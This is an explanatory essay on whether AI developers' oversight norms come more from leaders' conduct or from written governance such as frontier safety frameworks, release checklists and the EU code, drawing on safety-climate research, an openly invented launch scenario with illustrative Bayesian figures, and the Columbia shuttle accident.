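# Leaders' Conduct and Written Governance in AI Oversight Culture

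## Leaders' conduct, written governance and the norms of AI oversight

Organisations that develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) usually have written rules for how staff should check it, including which tests come before a release, who signs off, and what happens when something looks wrong. Their leaders also show staff, in meetings and in budgets, how much checking matters when it slows work down. Researchers disagree about which influences staff more. Some hold that staff learn mainly from watching leaders, others that written rules and structures matter more, and others that neither works without the other. Most of the controlled evidence comes from factories, hospitals, banks and software teams, and only part of it applies to AI.

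An invented case shows how leaders' conduct and written governance can interact. Four days before an AI company launches a new model, an engineer tells the launch meeting that nobody has explained an automatic alert from the software that monitors the model's behaviour. The company's written policy requires staff to resolve any such alert before release. The executive running the meeting might reply, "What would we need to know to ship?" or "Can you prove it is dangerous?"

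The written policy stays the same whichever reply the executive gives. If the executive asks what the group would need to know, the alert becomes an open question in the case for launching, and somebody will probably get time to investigate it. If the executive asks for proof of danger, the engineer has four days to show that the model is harmful, and an alert is poor evidence of harm until someone explains it. Even an executive who asks the friendlier question is assuming that the model will ship. The reply may have a larger effect later, when the next alert goes off and the engineer, or a colleague who was at the meeting, decides whether to mention it.

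### Conduct, documents and norms

Leader conduct means what leaders repeatedly do in front of staff: the questions they ask, how they respond to reported problems, and whom and what they reward or fund. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein counted such habits among the "embedding mechanisms" of a culture. A formal governance document is a written policy, framework, code, checklist or charter that sets out how people should oversee AI.

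An oversight norm is a group's shared expectation about how people check AI systems, who may stop them and what happens to a warning. Leaders' conduct and written documents are possible causes of these norms. In the launch example, the same policy could exist alongside a norm that an unexplained alert stops a launch, or a norm that it stops only launches that nobody senior is waiting for.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters in other industries, treats culture as what makes some safety actions thinkable and legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one. It also warns against treating a safety culture as a component that an organisation can install. Whether a legitimate objection changes anything still depends on authority, incentives and how the organisation makes decisions, so an engineer may feel free to object to a launch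 but have no power to delay it.

### Terms from organisational research

Safety climate is the shared perception among staff of how much safety counts when it competes with speed or output. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, argue that staff look for a pattern across many policies and practices, because these often contradict each other and no single rule or act can reveal the priority of safety. If supervisors keep ignoring safety problems, or attend to them only when production is on schedule, workers conclude that speed is rewarded. In earlier work on army field units, the same two researchers studied decisions in which safety conflicted with the mission. The share of decisions that favoured safety predicted how highly soldiers rated its priority, and the consistency of the decisions predicted how far the soldiers agreed with each other. By that reasoning,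 staff learn more from a launch week than from a quiet one. *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, a study of what leads to safe behaviour over time, traces climate to continuing contact among colleagues as well as with leaders.

Psychological safety is the shared belief in a team that admitting errors or raising doubts will not bring punishment. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, distinguishes it from group cohesion, which can make people less willing to disagree, and from permissiveness. Edmondson quotes two nurses from different teams at one hospital. One explained that drug errors are serious, so "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". The other reported, "You get put on trial!" The two presumably worked under the same hospital-wide rules, which makes the contrast suggestive, but the first nurse gave the toxicity of the drugs as the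 reason for openness, so the kind of work may explain part of the difference. The concept does not favour conduct over documents, and *Breaking the silence*, a paper on workplace mistreatment, lists leaders' behaviour, organisational policies, group norms and what happened to people who spoke up before as influences on psychological safety.

Voice is speaking up to people with the power to act, at some risk to oneself. *Investigating voice in action teams* quotes a definition by the management scholar Elizabeth Morrison as the basis for much later research. That definition covers only informal and discretionary communication, and the review also separates voice from whistleblowing. If an AI company requires engineers to report every alert, part of what used to be voice becomes a duty. A change in the number of reports after such a rule would then be weak evidence of whether people feel freer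 to speak.

An organisation's espoused priority is the one it states, and its enacted priority is the one its decisions reveal. Zohar and Luria give the example of a supervisor who tells workers to skip certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind. Organisation theorists call a lasting gap of this kind decoupling, where the policy exists but changes little in daily practice. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) found a version of it in technology companies, where individual and team incentives often did not match the company's mission statement.

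### The documents

Companies and governments write several kinds of documents that bear on AI oversight. Many of the examples below appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February survey of the field (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Companies often revise these documents, so some details may have changed since then.

- Frontier safety frameworks tie levels of model capability or risk to required safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A newer example, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites, is version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI, dated July 2026.
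- Internal AI-use policies set the conditions under which staff may build, adopt or deploy AI systems. Microsoft's Responsible AI Program does this work inside the company: teams may deploy a model with a low or medium risk rating if they meet the programme's requirements.
- Release checklists specify what must happen before a model goes out, and who approves it. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, gives each of its models a risk score from 1 to 5. At the two lowest scores engineering teams only document their evaluation results. A score of 4 calls for a detailed risk assessment and the approval of a business unit leader, and a score of 5 for the approval of an independent committee.
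- Policies for raising concerns tell staff where to take a warning and what protection they have. Because much AI development happens behind closed doors, some governance frameworks protect whistleblowers who disclose possible risks to the authorities, as Bengio and colleagues note.
- Board and committee charters fix who sits on an oversight body and what that body may block. The power of NVIDIA's AI ethics committee to approve or refuse models with a score of 5 is the sort of provision that belongs in one.
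- Legal codes bind companies from outside, or help them to comply with laws that do. California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents, South Korea has passed a framework act covering "high-impact" systems, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

A company could write leaders' conduct into these documents, for instance by requiring an executive to answer every unresolved alert in writing. Few companies do much of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 providers, and one of its criteria was "tone from the top", the commitment that leaders express to managing risk. The AI developers Anthropic, G42 and xAI each scored 50%, mostly for general statements of commitment, while Meta and Google DeepMind each scored 10%. On risk culture, 8 of the 12 scored 10% or lower. Anthropic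 scored 50% on that criterion for promising regular mandatory training in information security, which doesn't address how executives treat warnings. The scores grade published text, so they may not reflect how carefully a company's leaders act.

### Who counts as a leader

A chief executive, a head of research and a team manager are all leaders, but they influence engineers in different ways. The chief executive sets launch dates and budgets for the whole company. The head of research decides which projects get people and computing power. The team manager assigns the week's work and responds to it, often within the hour.

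Zohar and Luria argue that this last kind of contact weighs most. Supervisors praise, criticise and assign desirable or undesirable work every day, while company rewards, such as a pay rise or a good annual review, come late and are uncertain. People tend to give too much weight to frequent and immediate consequences. The data fitted this argument, because the climate of the work group fully accounted for the relationship between the climate of the whole organisation and safe behaviour. Top management's priorities seemed to reach workers through the way their supervisor acted on those priorities. The evidence is correlational, and it concerns physical safety in supervised work, where a manager can see an unsafe act as it happens, whereas a manager in an AI company may not notice that an engineer has stopped looking at alerts.

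Chief executives also have little time for ordinary staff. The business scholars Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria, cited in BloombergQuint's *CEOs Have to Go to Lots of Meetings*, found that chief executives spent 72% of their working time in meetings, and 55% of that meeting time with senior executives of their own companies. Leaders of small AI laboratories are probably less distant from their staff.

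Even so, distant leaders can matter a good deal to whether employees speak up. *Speaking up to higher-ups* draws on 89 interviews in two manufacturing units and two research and development units of a high-tech multinational. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they cited leaders two to five levels above them (skip-level leaders) nearly as often as their immediate bosses. These are employees' own accounts, and the reasons they gave may differ from what actually stopped them. Still, the research units are more like an AI company than the manufacturing units are, and a warning about a launch usually has to go above the engineer's own manager before anyone can act on it.

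The two findings are compatible if senior leaders influence employees through more than one route. Rofcanin's *Leadership in Layers*, a review of research on skip-level leaders, distinguishes these leaders' direct relationship with employees from their indirect one through the immediate supervisor. Both could operate in the launch meeting. The engineer hears the executive's reply, and so does the engineer's manager, who learns what to ask the next time someone brings an alert to a team meeting.

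### Size, ease of change and duration

Arguments about leaders' conduct and governance documents often treat how large an influence is, how easy it is to change and how long it lasts as one question, though the answers can differ.

To measure the size of each influence, a researcher would vary the executive's reply and the policy separately, and compare what engineers do with the next alert. But the two changes have no common unit. A slightly kinder reply is a small change in conduct, while a release system that stays locked until a second person signs is a large change in written governance. Comparing these would make the rule appear stronger, whereas comparing a vague statement of principles with an executive who sacks the engineer would make conduct appear stronger. The size of each influence may also depend on the other. Zohar and Luria found that more formal procedures went with smaller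 differences between work groups, which they attributed to supervisors having less discretion, though these effects were smaller than the link between organisational climate and group climate.

Written rules are easier to change than leaders' conduct in some cases but not in others. A company can amend a policy in an afternoon, whereas an executive who has spent twenty years demanding proof of danger will not easily stop in launch week. But major legislation typically takes years, as Bengio and colleagues note, and a new executive can act differently from the first day.

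It is also unclear whether written rules or leaders' conduct has the more lasting effect. A document can outlast everyone who signed it, but frontier safety frameworks have changed quickly. Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its framework in 2024 and version 3.0 in 2025. A leader's conduct ends when the leader leaves, but staff may pass on what they learned from it to newcomers for years. A board that wanted safer launches next quarter might therefore sensibly start with the documents, even if it believed conduct was the stronger influence, because it could change them in time.

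### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing the field has to an official summary of the science. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its section on risk management has the heading "Leadership commitment and incentives shape risk management practices".

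The text under that heading makes a weaker claim. Bengio and colleagues write that organisational culture, leadership structure and incentives affect risk management "in various ways", citing one study, by Rakova and colleagues. In the next sentence they describe leadership commitment and incentives as "often relevant" to how policies operate in practice, without a citation. They then discuss internal review panels, ethics boards, trusts and outside audits, which are mostly matters of formal structure. They don't estimate how much leadership matters or compare it with written policy in this passage.

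Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations in late 2019, finding them through existing contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. All 26 worked on responsible AI, 11 of them as volunteers outside their official jobs, and 21 were in the United States. They knew a great deal about the obstacles they met, but they were not a sample of staff in general. The researchers did not observe leaders or measure whether oversight improved. The interviews also took place before the first frontier safety frameworks, which date from 2023.

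The interviews offer a plausible account of leaders' role. Most participants described organisations that acted on AI harms only under outside pressure, usually from the press or the law. In a few, determined employees had lobbied leaders until responsible AI became a company-wide priority, after which it was sometimes easier to get resources and set up company-wide processes. Leaders' backing and formal processes arrived together in those cases, so their separate effects are unclear from the interviews. The interviews also suggest that staff can influence leaders, which a simple comparison of leaders' conduct with written governance leaves out.

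The same report's evidence for written governance is hardly stronger. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on whether AI risk management practices work in the real world, and they describe the effectiveness of frontier safety frameworks as uncertain. There are few external checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks, partly because most of the frameworks are recent and nobody has standardised the audits. One study found that companies kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments to the White House much better than others. Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to assess in detail how the new laws will affect companies' practices or the risks themselves.

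## The case that staff learn oversight norms from what leaders do

Management in most companies, and perhaps all, formally ranks workers' safety above profit, as Zohar and Polachek (2014) point out in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*. A new employee who reads a policy saying so therefore learns little about how this company differs from any other. To find out what happens when a warning threatens a deadline, the employee has to watch what leaders do. On this view, staff learn oversight norms mainly by watching leaders, and they interpret the written rules based on what they have seen.

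### Schein's embedding mechanisms

Schein's 1990 article *Organizational Culture* defines a group's culture as the assumptions it developed while solving its problems, which worked well enough for members to accept them as valid and therefore teach them to newcomers. By this definition, a group has to get its culture by trying things and seeing how they turn out, not by reading about one.

Schein uses an example from training groups to show how a norm begins. A member attacks the leader in front of everyone. The leader hits back, the others stay silent or approve, and the attacker apologises. The group has now begun to form a norm that nobody attacks the leader. If the same thing happens again, the norm may become a belief and later an assumption that members no longer discuss. If the leader and the group keep responding in some other way, a different norm forms.

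Schein called the main ways in which leaders pass on their assumptions "primary embedding mechanisms". *Embedding Mechanisms*, a short summary of the 2010 edition of Schein's book on culture and leadership, lists six:

- what leaders regularly attend to, measure and control
- how they react to critical incidents and crises
- how they allocate resources
- how they deliberately model, teach and coach
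- how they hand out rewards and status
- whom they recruit, promote and expel

The six secondary mechanisms are the organisation's design and structure, its systems and procedures, its rites and rituals, its buildings, the stories people tell about important events, and formal statements such as creeds and charters. Most documents that govern AI oversight belong in this group. A frontier safety framework is largely a formal statement, and a release checklist is a procedure.

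In Schein's scheme, the secondary mechanisms support a climate only if they are consistent with the primary ones. The 1990 article suggests that this is because anyone can read an organisation's statement of philosophy, but what it means to members depends on assumptions they formed from experience. If a policy allows any employee to halt a release, an engineer who has watched managers welcome three warnings will take it as a description of how the company works, while one who has seen three warnings brushed aside will probably assume it was written for outsiders.

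Schein also mentions leadership-training studies from the 1940s and 1950s in which foremen's attitudes changed a good deal during a course but reverted once the foremen returned to work. This fits the idea that formal instruction influences people less than their daily setting does, although that setting includes colleagues as well as bosses.

The scheme is a set of hypotheses more than a tested theory. Schein relied heavily on observations from consulting, and wrote in 1990 that researchers on culture were still seeking hypotheses. The distinction between primary and secondary also doesn't match the one between conduct and documents very well, since a written bonus formula is a document that settles how leaders hand out rewards. One of Schein's own examples counts against the scheme. An aerospace company trusted its employees to keep their own hours until the government imposed controls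 on all its contractors and the company had to install time clocks. The controls undermined a climate of trust that had grown over 30 years, though Schein left open whether the company's deeper assumption about people would change too.

### What staff learn when safety and output conflict

Dov Zohar, a management researcher at the Technion in Israel, developed a narrower, more easily tested theory. Zohar and Luria distinguish between policies, which set goals; procedures, which give guidelines for reaching them; and practices, which are how supervisors apply both. Supervisors have room for judgement because procedures rarely cover every situation. Procedures also conflict with each other, since a company wants its work done both quickly and safely.

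Zohar and Polachek argue that staff therefore attend mostly to what happens when safety and production conflict. A supervisor who cares about safety and one who doesn't may behave the same way when production is on schedule, but their behaviour differs when the safe procedure would make the team late. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Production often takes priority over safety*, Zohar contrasts the safety statement on a company's wall with what workers "hear and are evaluated on", which is how much they produce and how fast.

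Zohar and Polachek also explain why a gap between policy and practice can last. The policy earns the company approval from outsiders, while loose enforcement keeps it from disrupting daily operations. Employees who understand this have good reason to discount the policy.

The evidence that climate matters is fairly strong. Zohar and Polachek cite several meta-analyses in which safety climate predicted safety performance and injuries at least as well as any other known indicator of risk, including unguarded physical hazards. The evidence that leaders produce the climate is weaker. Zohar and Luria cite work by Simard and Marchand in which supervisors' safety practices were the main predictor of safe behaviour and top management's commitment added little. *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices* (Zohar and Luria, 2004) linked army leaders' decisions to soldiers'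 perceptions, but it used supervisors' "scripts" as a stand-in for their actual behaviour. These findings are correlations, and a unit that already takes safety seriously may also push its leader to do so.

A factory supervisor faces conflicts between safety and speed all the time. In an AI company the most serious ones probably come around releases, so engineers have fewer to learn from, but more people watch each one.

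### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how a single decision can outweigh a policy. Suppose that leaders are of two kinds, those who put safety first and those who do not, and that a new engineer thinks each kind equally likely. The engineer then sees some piece of evidence and updates:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if leaders put safety first ÷ chance of the evidence if they do not)

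All the inputs in this example are invented. If 95% of leaders who put safety first would issue an oversight policy, and 80% of the others would too, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. Seeing a policy therefore moves the engineer's odds that a leader puts safety first from 1 to 1.19, which is a probability of 54%. The table repeats this calculation for decisions about a flagged problem, assuming that 70% of safety-first leaders and 10% of the others would delay a launch over it.

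| What the engineer sees | Chance if leaders put safety first | Chance if they do not | Belief that they put safety first, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| One delay | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| One dismissal | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| Two dismissals | 9% | 81% | 10% |

Seeing the policy first does little to reduce the effect of a dismissal. After one dismissal, the engineer's belief is 28% with the policy and 25% without it. The belief also recovers slowly, reaching only 44% when one delay follows two dismissals. In a quiet week both kinds of leader behave alike, so the ratio is 1 and the engineer's belief doesn't change.

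How far an action shifts the engineer's belief depends on how much more likely one kind of leader is to take it than the other, so the arithmetic does not favour conduct over written policy as such. Suppose a policy gave an outside body the power to block launches, and 70% of safety-first leaders but only 10% of the others would sign it. Signing would then raise the engineer's belief to 88%, exactly as a delay does. Conduct can also be uninformative. Software that monitors AI models may raise many false alarms, which any sensible leader would dismiss. If 80% of safety-first leaders and 95% of the others would dismiss a particular alert, one dismissal lowers the belief only to 46%. The argument for conduct therefore depends on a further claim, that leaders usually give up little by issuing a policy and a lot by accepting a delay. This seems right for general statements of commitment.

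The calculation also counts the two dismissals as separate pieces of evidence. If the executive dismissed both alerts for the same good reason, and explained it, the second dismissal should carry much less weight. The calculation covers only what staff believe about their leaders. A release system that stays locked until someone resolves the alert would stop a launch whatever the engineer believed.

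### Questions and responses

Leaders' questions influence staff partly by directing their attention. People prepare for the questions they expect, and they notice what leaders never ask about. Zohar (2014) describes the safety messages in everyday talk at work as weak and fleeting, and counts what a supervisor leaves out as one of them. If a manager asks every morning whether the launch is on schedule and never asks about open alerts, engineers will prepare to discuss the schedule rather than the alerts.

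A reminder to be careful does little to correct this. Zohar and Polachek contrast a supervisor who talks about production and adds a general reminder to work safely with one who names the safety rule that applies to the current job. In an AI team, the second kind of manager might ask which open alerts affect the feature that ships on Thursday, so someone has to know the answer.

A leader's questions also set the burden of proof, as the executive's reply did in the launch example. Suppose the engineer can say only that the alert has a 20% chance of reflecting a serious fault. The launch goes ahead if the executive asks for proof of danger and is held back if the executive asks for proof of safety, because the engineer can provide neither. Most early warnings are similarly uncertain, so the choice of question often settles the decision before anyone has looked at the evidence.

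Leaders' responses to warnings influence staff in a different way, by shaping what they expect to happen if they speak up. An engineer with a doubt can weigh the likelihood and importance of changing something against the likelihood and severity of a penalty. A leader who ridicules a warning makes a penalty more likely. Thanking people warmly for their warnings keeps the penalty low, but if the leader never acts on the warnings, engineers will gradually conclude that reporting changes nothing, and some will stop.

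Repetition matters for both questions and responses. A single reply is ambiguous, since the executive may have been tired or known something the engineer didn't. It also reaches only the people in the room, and a norm requires a shared expectation. Zohar and Polachek argue that leaders must change their messages in routine daily exchanges, and keep to the change, so that group members have similar experiences and can each check that the new priority is real. They expect the improvement to last only as long as supervisors keep showing the new priority.

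However, people may not keep the running total that Bayes' rule requires. Zohar and Luria point to recency bias, the tendency to give the latest outcomes more weight than the whole record. If engineers have this bias, one dismissal last week could undo much of the trust built last year. A leader who has reformed could also regain trust faster than the table indicates.

### The Columbia accident

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs the 16 days of the mission from e-mails, logs and transcripts. Unlike surveys of safety climate, it quotes managers at NASA, the US space agency, directly.

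NASA had plenty of written rules relevant to the problem. The shuttle's design requirements forbade the tank to shed debris. A case study by NASA (2011) notes that formal procedures for obtaining military images of a shuttle in orbit had long existed, though staff had rarely used them. Programme rules required the Mission Management Team, the senior managers in charge of the flight, to meet every day, but it met only five times. NASA even had safety posters that read, "If it's not safe, say so."

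Analysts reviewing the launch film on January 17 had never seen such a large piece of debris hit the shuttle so late in its ascent, and no camera had a clear view of the impact. Over the next few days, staff made three requests for outside images of the wing. On the morning of January 22, the Department of Defense began to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the images and who wanted them. None could name a requirement, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said she had not known that the engineers analysing the strike wanted images, but the Board observed that she had never asked them.

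Managers' questions drew attention away from the wing. The Board found that managers asked who was requesting the photographs instead of assessing the merits of the request. At a meeting on January 24, a manager summarised the engineers' analysis for Ham and mentioned that it had a lot of uncertainty. Ham asked, "It would be a turnaround issue only?", meaning one for repair between flights. The manager agreed. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes did not mention the debris strike.

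The burden of proof had also shifted. A manager at the contractor that ran shuttle operations told the engineers that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked the engineers what that meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the images they needed to assess it. The Board described this as a reversal of NASA's usual requirement to prove that a situation was safe.

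The engineers soon became less willing to press the point. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team analysing the strike, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He showed a printed copy to a colleague but did not send it, and later explained that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day someone in mission operations offered to pursue the images by another route. Rocha declined because managers had already decided and he thought his team was unlikely to change their minds without definitive data. The team considered adding a slide about the images to its presentation, then dropped the idea. Members told investigators that they had expected ridicule from peers and managers if they raised contrary views. The posters and procedures had not removed the engineers' fear of a penalty or their sense that speaking up was useless.

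An engineer at another NASA centre, who had no part in those exchanges, simulated landings with two flat tyres. He sent the favourable results to a wide group and the worst ones only to his own managers and a few selected engineers.

Some details fit less well with the case that staff learn from leaders' conduct. Before the previous flight, a formal review had accepted the reasoning that it was safe to fly with foam losses, so managers and engineers already had a written answer to concerns about foam. Managers also used rules to stop the request for images, insisting on official channels while taking informal advice themselves. The rules had force, but managers chose which ones to enforce. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised both managers and engineers for deferring to cumbersome regulations over the fundamentals of safety. The engineers themselves also concluded that the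 strike posed no danger to the flight, using a tool calibrated on debris about 400 times smaller. More receptive managers might still have received a reassuring answer, although they would probably have had the images to check it against.

The Columbia case is closer to an AI launch than most of the factory evidence. Specialists had an ambiguous warning, and a further test could have made it clearer with some delay to the schedule. AI companies are better placed in one respect, because a company that receives an alert four days before a release can still postpone it, whereas Columbia was already in orbit when the analysts saw the film.

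### The romance of leadership

In 1985 the management scholars James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich argued that people exaggerate how much leaders affect results. A company's results depend on its employees, its market and events outside its control, and a leader is a much simpler explanation. They called this bias the romance of leadership. *Leading questions* recounts that observers in their three experiments were more likely to credit or blame the leader when an outcome was extremely good or bad.

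Because the loss of a shuttle is an extreme outcome, investigators, the engineers they interviewed and later readers of the transcripts may have given Ham's questions too much weight. The findings of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board support this suspicion. The Board found nearly the same pattern in the loss of Challenger in 1986, under different administrators, and traced both accidents partly to budget limits and schedule pressure from the White House and Congress. In the months before Columbia's flight, NASA headquarters was holding to a launch date of February 19, 2004 for a section of the International Space Station, and by December 2002 the schedule had no slack. Another manager in Ham's position might well have asked the same questions. The Board held individuals responsible for their actions, but it concluded that retirements, resignations and transfers would not solve NASA's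 problems.

Later research has weakened one part of the romance theory. In 1987 Meindl and Ehrlich gave 111 business students information about a company, and varied whether it credited the company's performance to leadership, employees, the market or regulation. Students who read that leadership was responsible rated the company as more profitable and less risky. Hammond, Schyns and colleagues tried to replicate this result in the four studies of *The Romance of Leadership*, which together did not support it. *Romance of leadership and evaluation of organizational failure*, an experiment, likewise found that people did not necessarily judge a bad outcome more harshly when leadership had caused it. The 1985 finding still stands, because these studies tested whether crediting leaders changes how people value a result, not whether people credit leaders accurately.

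Defenders of the conduct view can reply that the bias towards overrating leaders' power concerns outcomes such as profits and crashes, which have many causes outside a leader's control. A leader's response to one warning has a much more direct effect on what an engineer expects to happen to the next. The bias may even strengthen this effect, because staff who overrate their leaders' power will study their reactions more closely and change their own behaviour more in response, including what they say in meetings.

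That reply supports the claim that staff learn from leaders, but it doesn't answer two parts of the objection. Staff may learn the wrong lesson. If a regulator orders a delay, leaders of both kinds will comply, so by Bayes' rule the engineer's belief should stay at 50%. An engineer who credits the executive anyway will think the company is safer than it is. The same mistake can make a manager look indifferent when the cause is a deadline someone else imposed.

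The bias also makes accident reports and interviews weak evidence of how strongly leaders' conduct influences staff, because both rely on people's judgements about what leaders caused. Experiments that change supervisors' conduct in randomly chosen groups, as Zohar and Polachek did in a manufacturing company, are much less exposed to this problem. The Columbia case shows in detail how a leader's questions can silence a warning, but not how often this happens or whether a new manager under the same deadline would have behaved differently.

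## The case that written rules and structures matter more

People who put written governance first argue that rules and structures have more influence than leaders' conduct on what people do when a launch is near, including what the leaders do, and that an organisation can depend on rules and structures for longer. They can accept that staff watch their leaders closely. But if another manager under the same deadline would have asked the same questions as Linda Ham, replacing her would have done little for the next crew, and they think the same is true of most organisations.

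The Columbia case gives some support to the view that written rules matter more. When Ham asked who had a "requirement" for images of the wing, a written rule requiring them after every large debris strike would have settled the matter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later recommended requiring images of the shuttle in orbit on every flight.

### What documents can do that conduct cannot

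Documents can outlast the leaders who signed them, and changes to them leave a record. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework. In several places xAI had replaced "would" with "may", and it had dropped a commitment to let outside teams test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three internal councils, but version 3.0 has only an "appropriate governance function". Anyone can find such changes by comparing the two versions, while outsiders could not compare how executives spoke in meetings over the same months.

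Companies can still weaken their commitments in public, but lawmakers have tried to make this harder. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires signatories to record how and why they changed their frameworks. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) gives the largest developers 30 days to publish a justification for any material change.

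Documents can also bind leaders. An executive who dismisses an alert sets an example for the staff, but that example doesn't restrain the executive. A charter can give someone else the power to do so. Under the OpenAI framework that the scoring study assessed, a board committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic's framework promised a route to the board for reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the framework. Such provisions are rare. Nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for board oversight of risk. The provisions can also have gaps, as at OpenAI, where leaders could decide without the participation of the company's internal safety advisers.

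A written rule helps a dissenter by settling in advance who must prove what. In the invented launch meeting, the engineer could not show that the model was dangerous. But if the policy requires staff to resolve every alert before release, the engineer only has to show that this alert is still open, which anyone in the room can check.

Large internet companies use a rule of this kind to keep their services running. Their engineers agree with managers on an error budget, the amount of failure they will tolerate in a given period. A target of 99.9% availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once a service has used up its budget, the team can hold back new features without winning the argument again. *Unsafe at any AUC* attributes the success of error budgets to engineers' political achievement in getting leaders to commit in advance to the long-term value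 of reliability. Leaders can often override the budget, but this is deliberately difficult and requires a review afterwards. The comparison with AI safety is imperfect, because outages cost a company money and an unexplained alert may never cost it anything.

The timing of a rule matters too. People who set a threshold months before a launch have less reason to bend it than people deciding in launch week, because they don't yet know whose launch it will delay. *Unsafe at any AUC* similarly distinguishes permission to raise a concern from a prior agreement that the concern will be decisive. The advantage of setting a threshold early disappears if the threshold is vague, because the company still has to argue in launch week about what it means. The 12 companies all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining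 them.

Outsiders can also check whether a company has followed a written document and sometimes enforce it, whereas no official can penalize an executive for an impatient tone. California's Attorney General, for example, can compare what a company released with what its framework promised and sue over the difference.

Some structures work even when nobody is thinking about safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* quotes a 1915 factory-safety text that recommended building machines so that workers had to perform the safe act before continuing the job. A software release system that stays locked until a second person signs off applies the same idea. These are arguments about what rules could do, and trials of checklists and inspections test some of them directly.

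### A document that costs something

In the case for leaders' conduct, the Bayes' rule calculation treated a general policy as weak evidence that leaders put safety first, because nearly every company would issue one. A more demanding document can be stronger evidence. Suppose a company publishes a trigger under which it will not release a model that passes a certain test of dangerous ability until a named safeguard is in place, and an outside body can enforce this. Suppose also that 60% of leaders who put safety first would accept such a trigger, but only 10% of other leaders would. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones. The ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.10 = 6, so an engineer who began at even odds would now be 86% confident that the leaders put safety first. In the earlier example, the same engineer reached 88% after a leader delayed a launch over an alert.

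Refusing the trigger is informative as well. The ratio is then 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or 0.44, and the engineer's belief falls to 31%.

The next table adds a later dismissal of an alert, at the same rates as before (30% of safety-first leaders and 90% of the others). It also includes a trigger that the company can rewrite at any time, which 80% of safety-first leaders and 50% of the others might accept.

| What the company has published | Belief that leaders put safety first | Belief after one dismissed alert |
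|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 25% |
| A general policy | 54% | 28% |
| A trigger it can rewrite at will | 62% | 35% |
| An enforceable trigger | 86% | 67% |

An enforceable trigger leaves the engineer fairly confident even after a dismissal, although a second dismissal would lower that confidence to 40%. The trigger's strength as evidence depends on how much leaders stand to lose by accepting it. The same applies to conduct. An executive loses almost nothing by thanking an engineer for a warning, so a warm reply is weak evidence too.

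The calculation implies that the engineer learns nothing about the people in charge from a trigger that the law imposes on every company, just as she learns nothing from a delay that a regulator orders. Such a trigger can still stop a dangerous release. But because compulsory rules reveal little about anyone's priorities, they have to work by constraining people, so enforcement matters much more for them than for a voluntary promise.

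### Europe's attempt to write culture into a code

If culture matters as much as the defenders of conduct believe, a legislator might try to require a good one. The EU code does this in Measure 8.3, under which signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The chapter covers systemic risks, roughly the large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations. The measure gives seven examples of what a healthy culture looks like:

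- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
- People can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- The staff who assess risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to give an unbiased view and avoid excessive risks.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the framework.
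- Staff make real use of internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports appropriately.
- Every year the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy, which they can also easily find for themselves.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The example for tone is surprisingly easy to satisfy, since an executive could present the framework well to all staff and dismiss an alert the next day. The survey and reporting indicators are better because they concern what staff experience and what happens to a flagged problem. The survey comes close to measuring psychological safety. Reporting figures are harder to interpret, since a low number of reports might mean that there are few problems or that people are afraid to report them. Somebody also still has to judge whether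 the company's response was "appropriate".

The measure also binds companies only loosely. Its seven items are examples, joined by "and/or", so a company need not meet any particular one. Companies can also decline to sign the code and show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later. The code's drafters thought that legal protection for whistleblowers had gaps, and recommended that the EU's AI Office set up its own whistleblowing channel.

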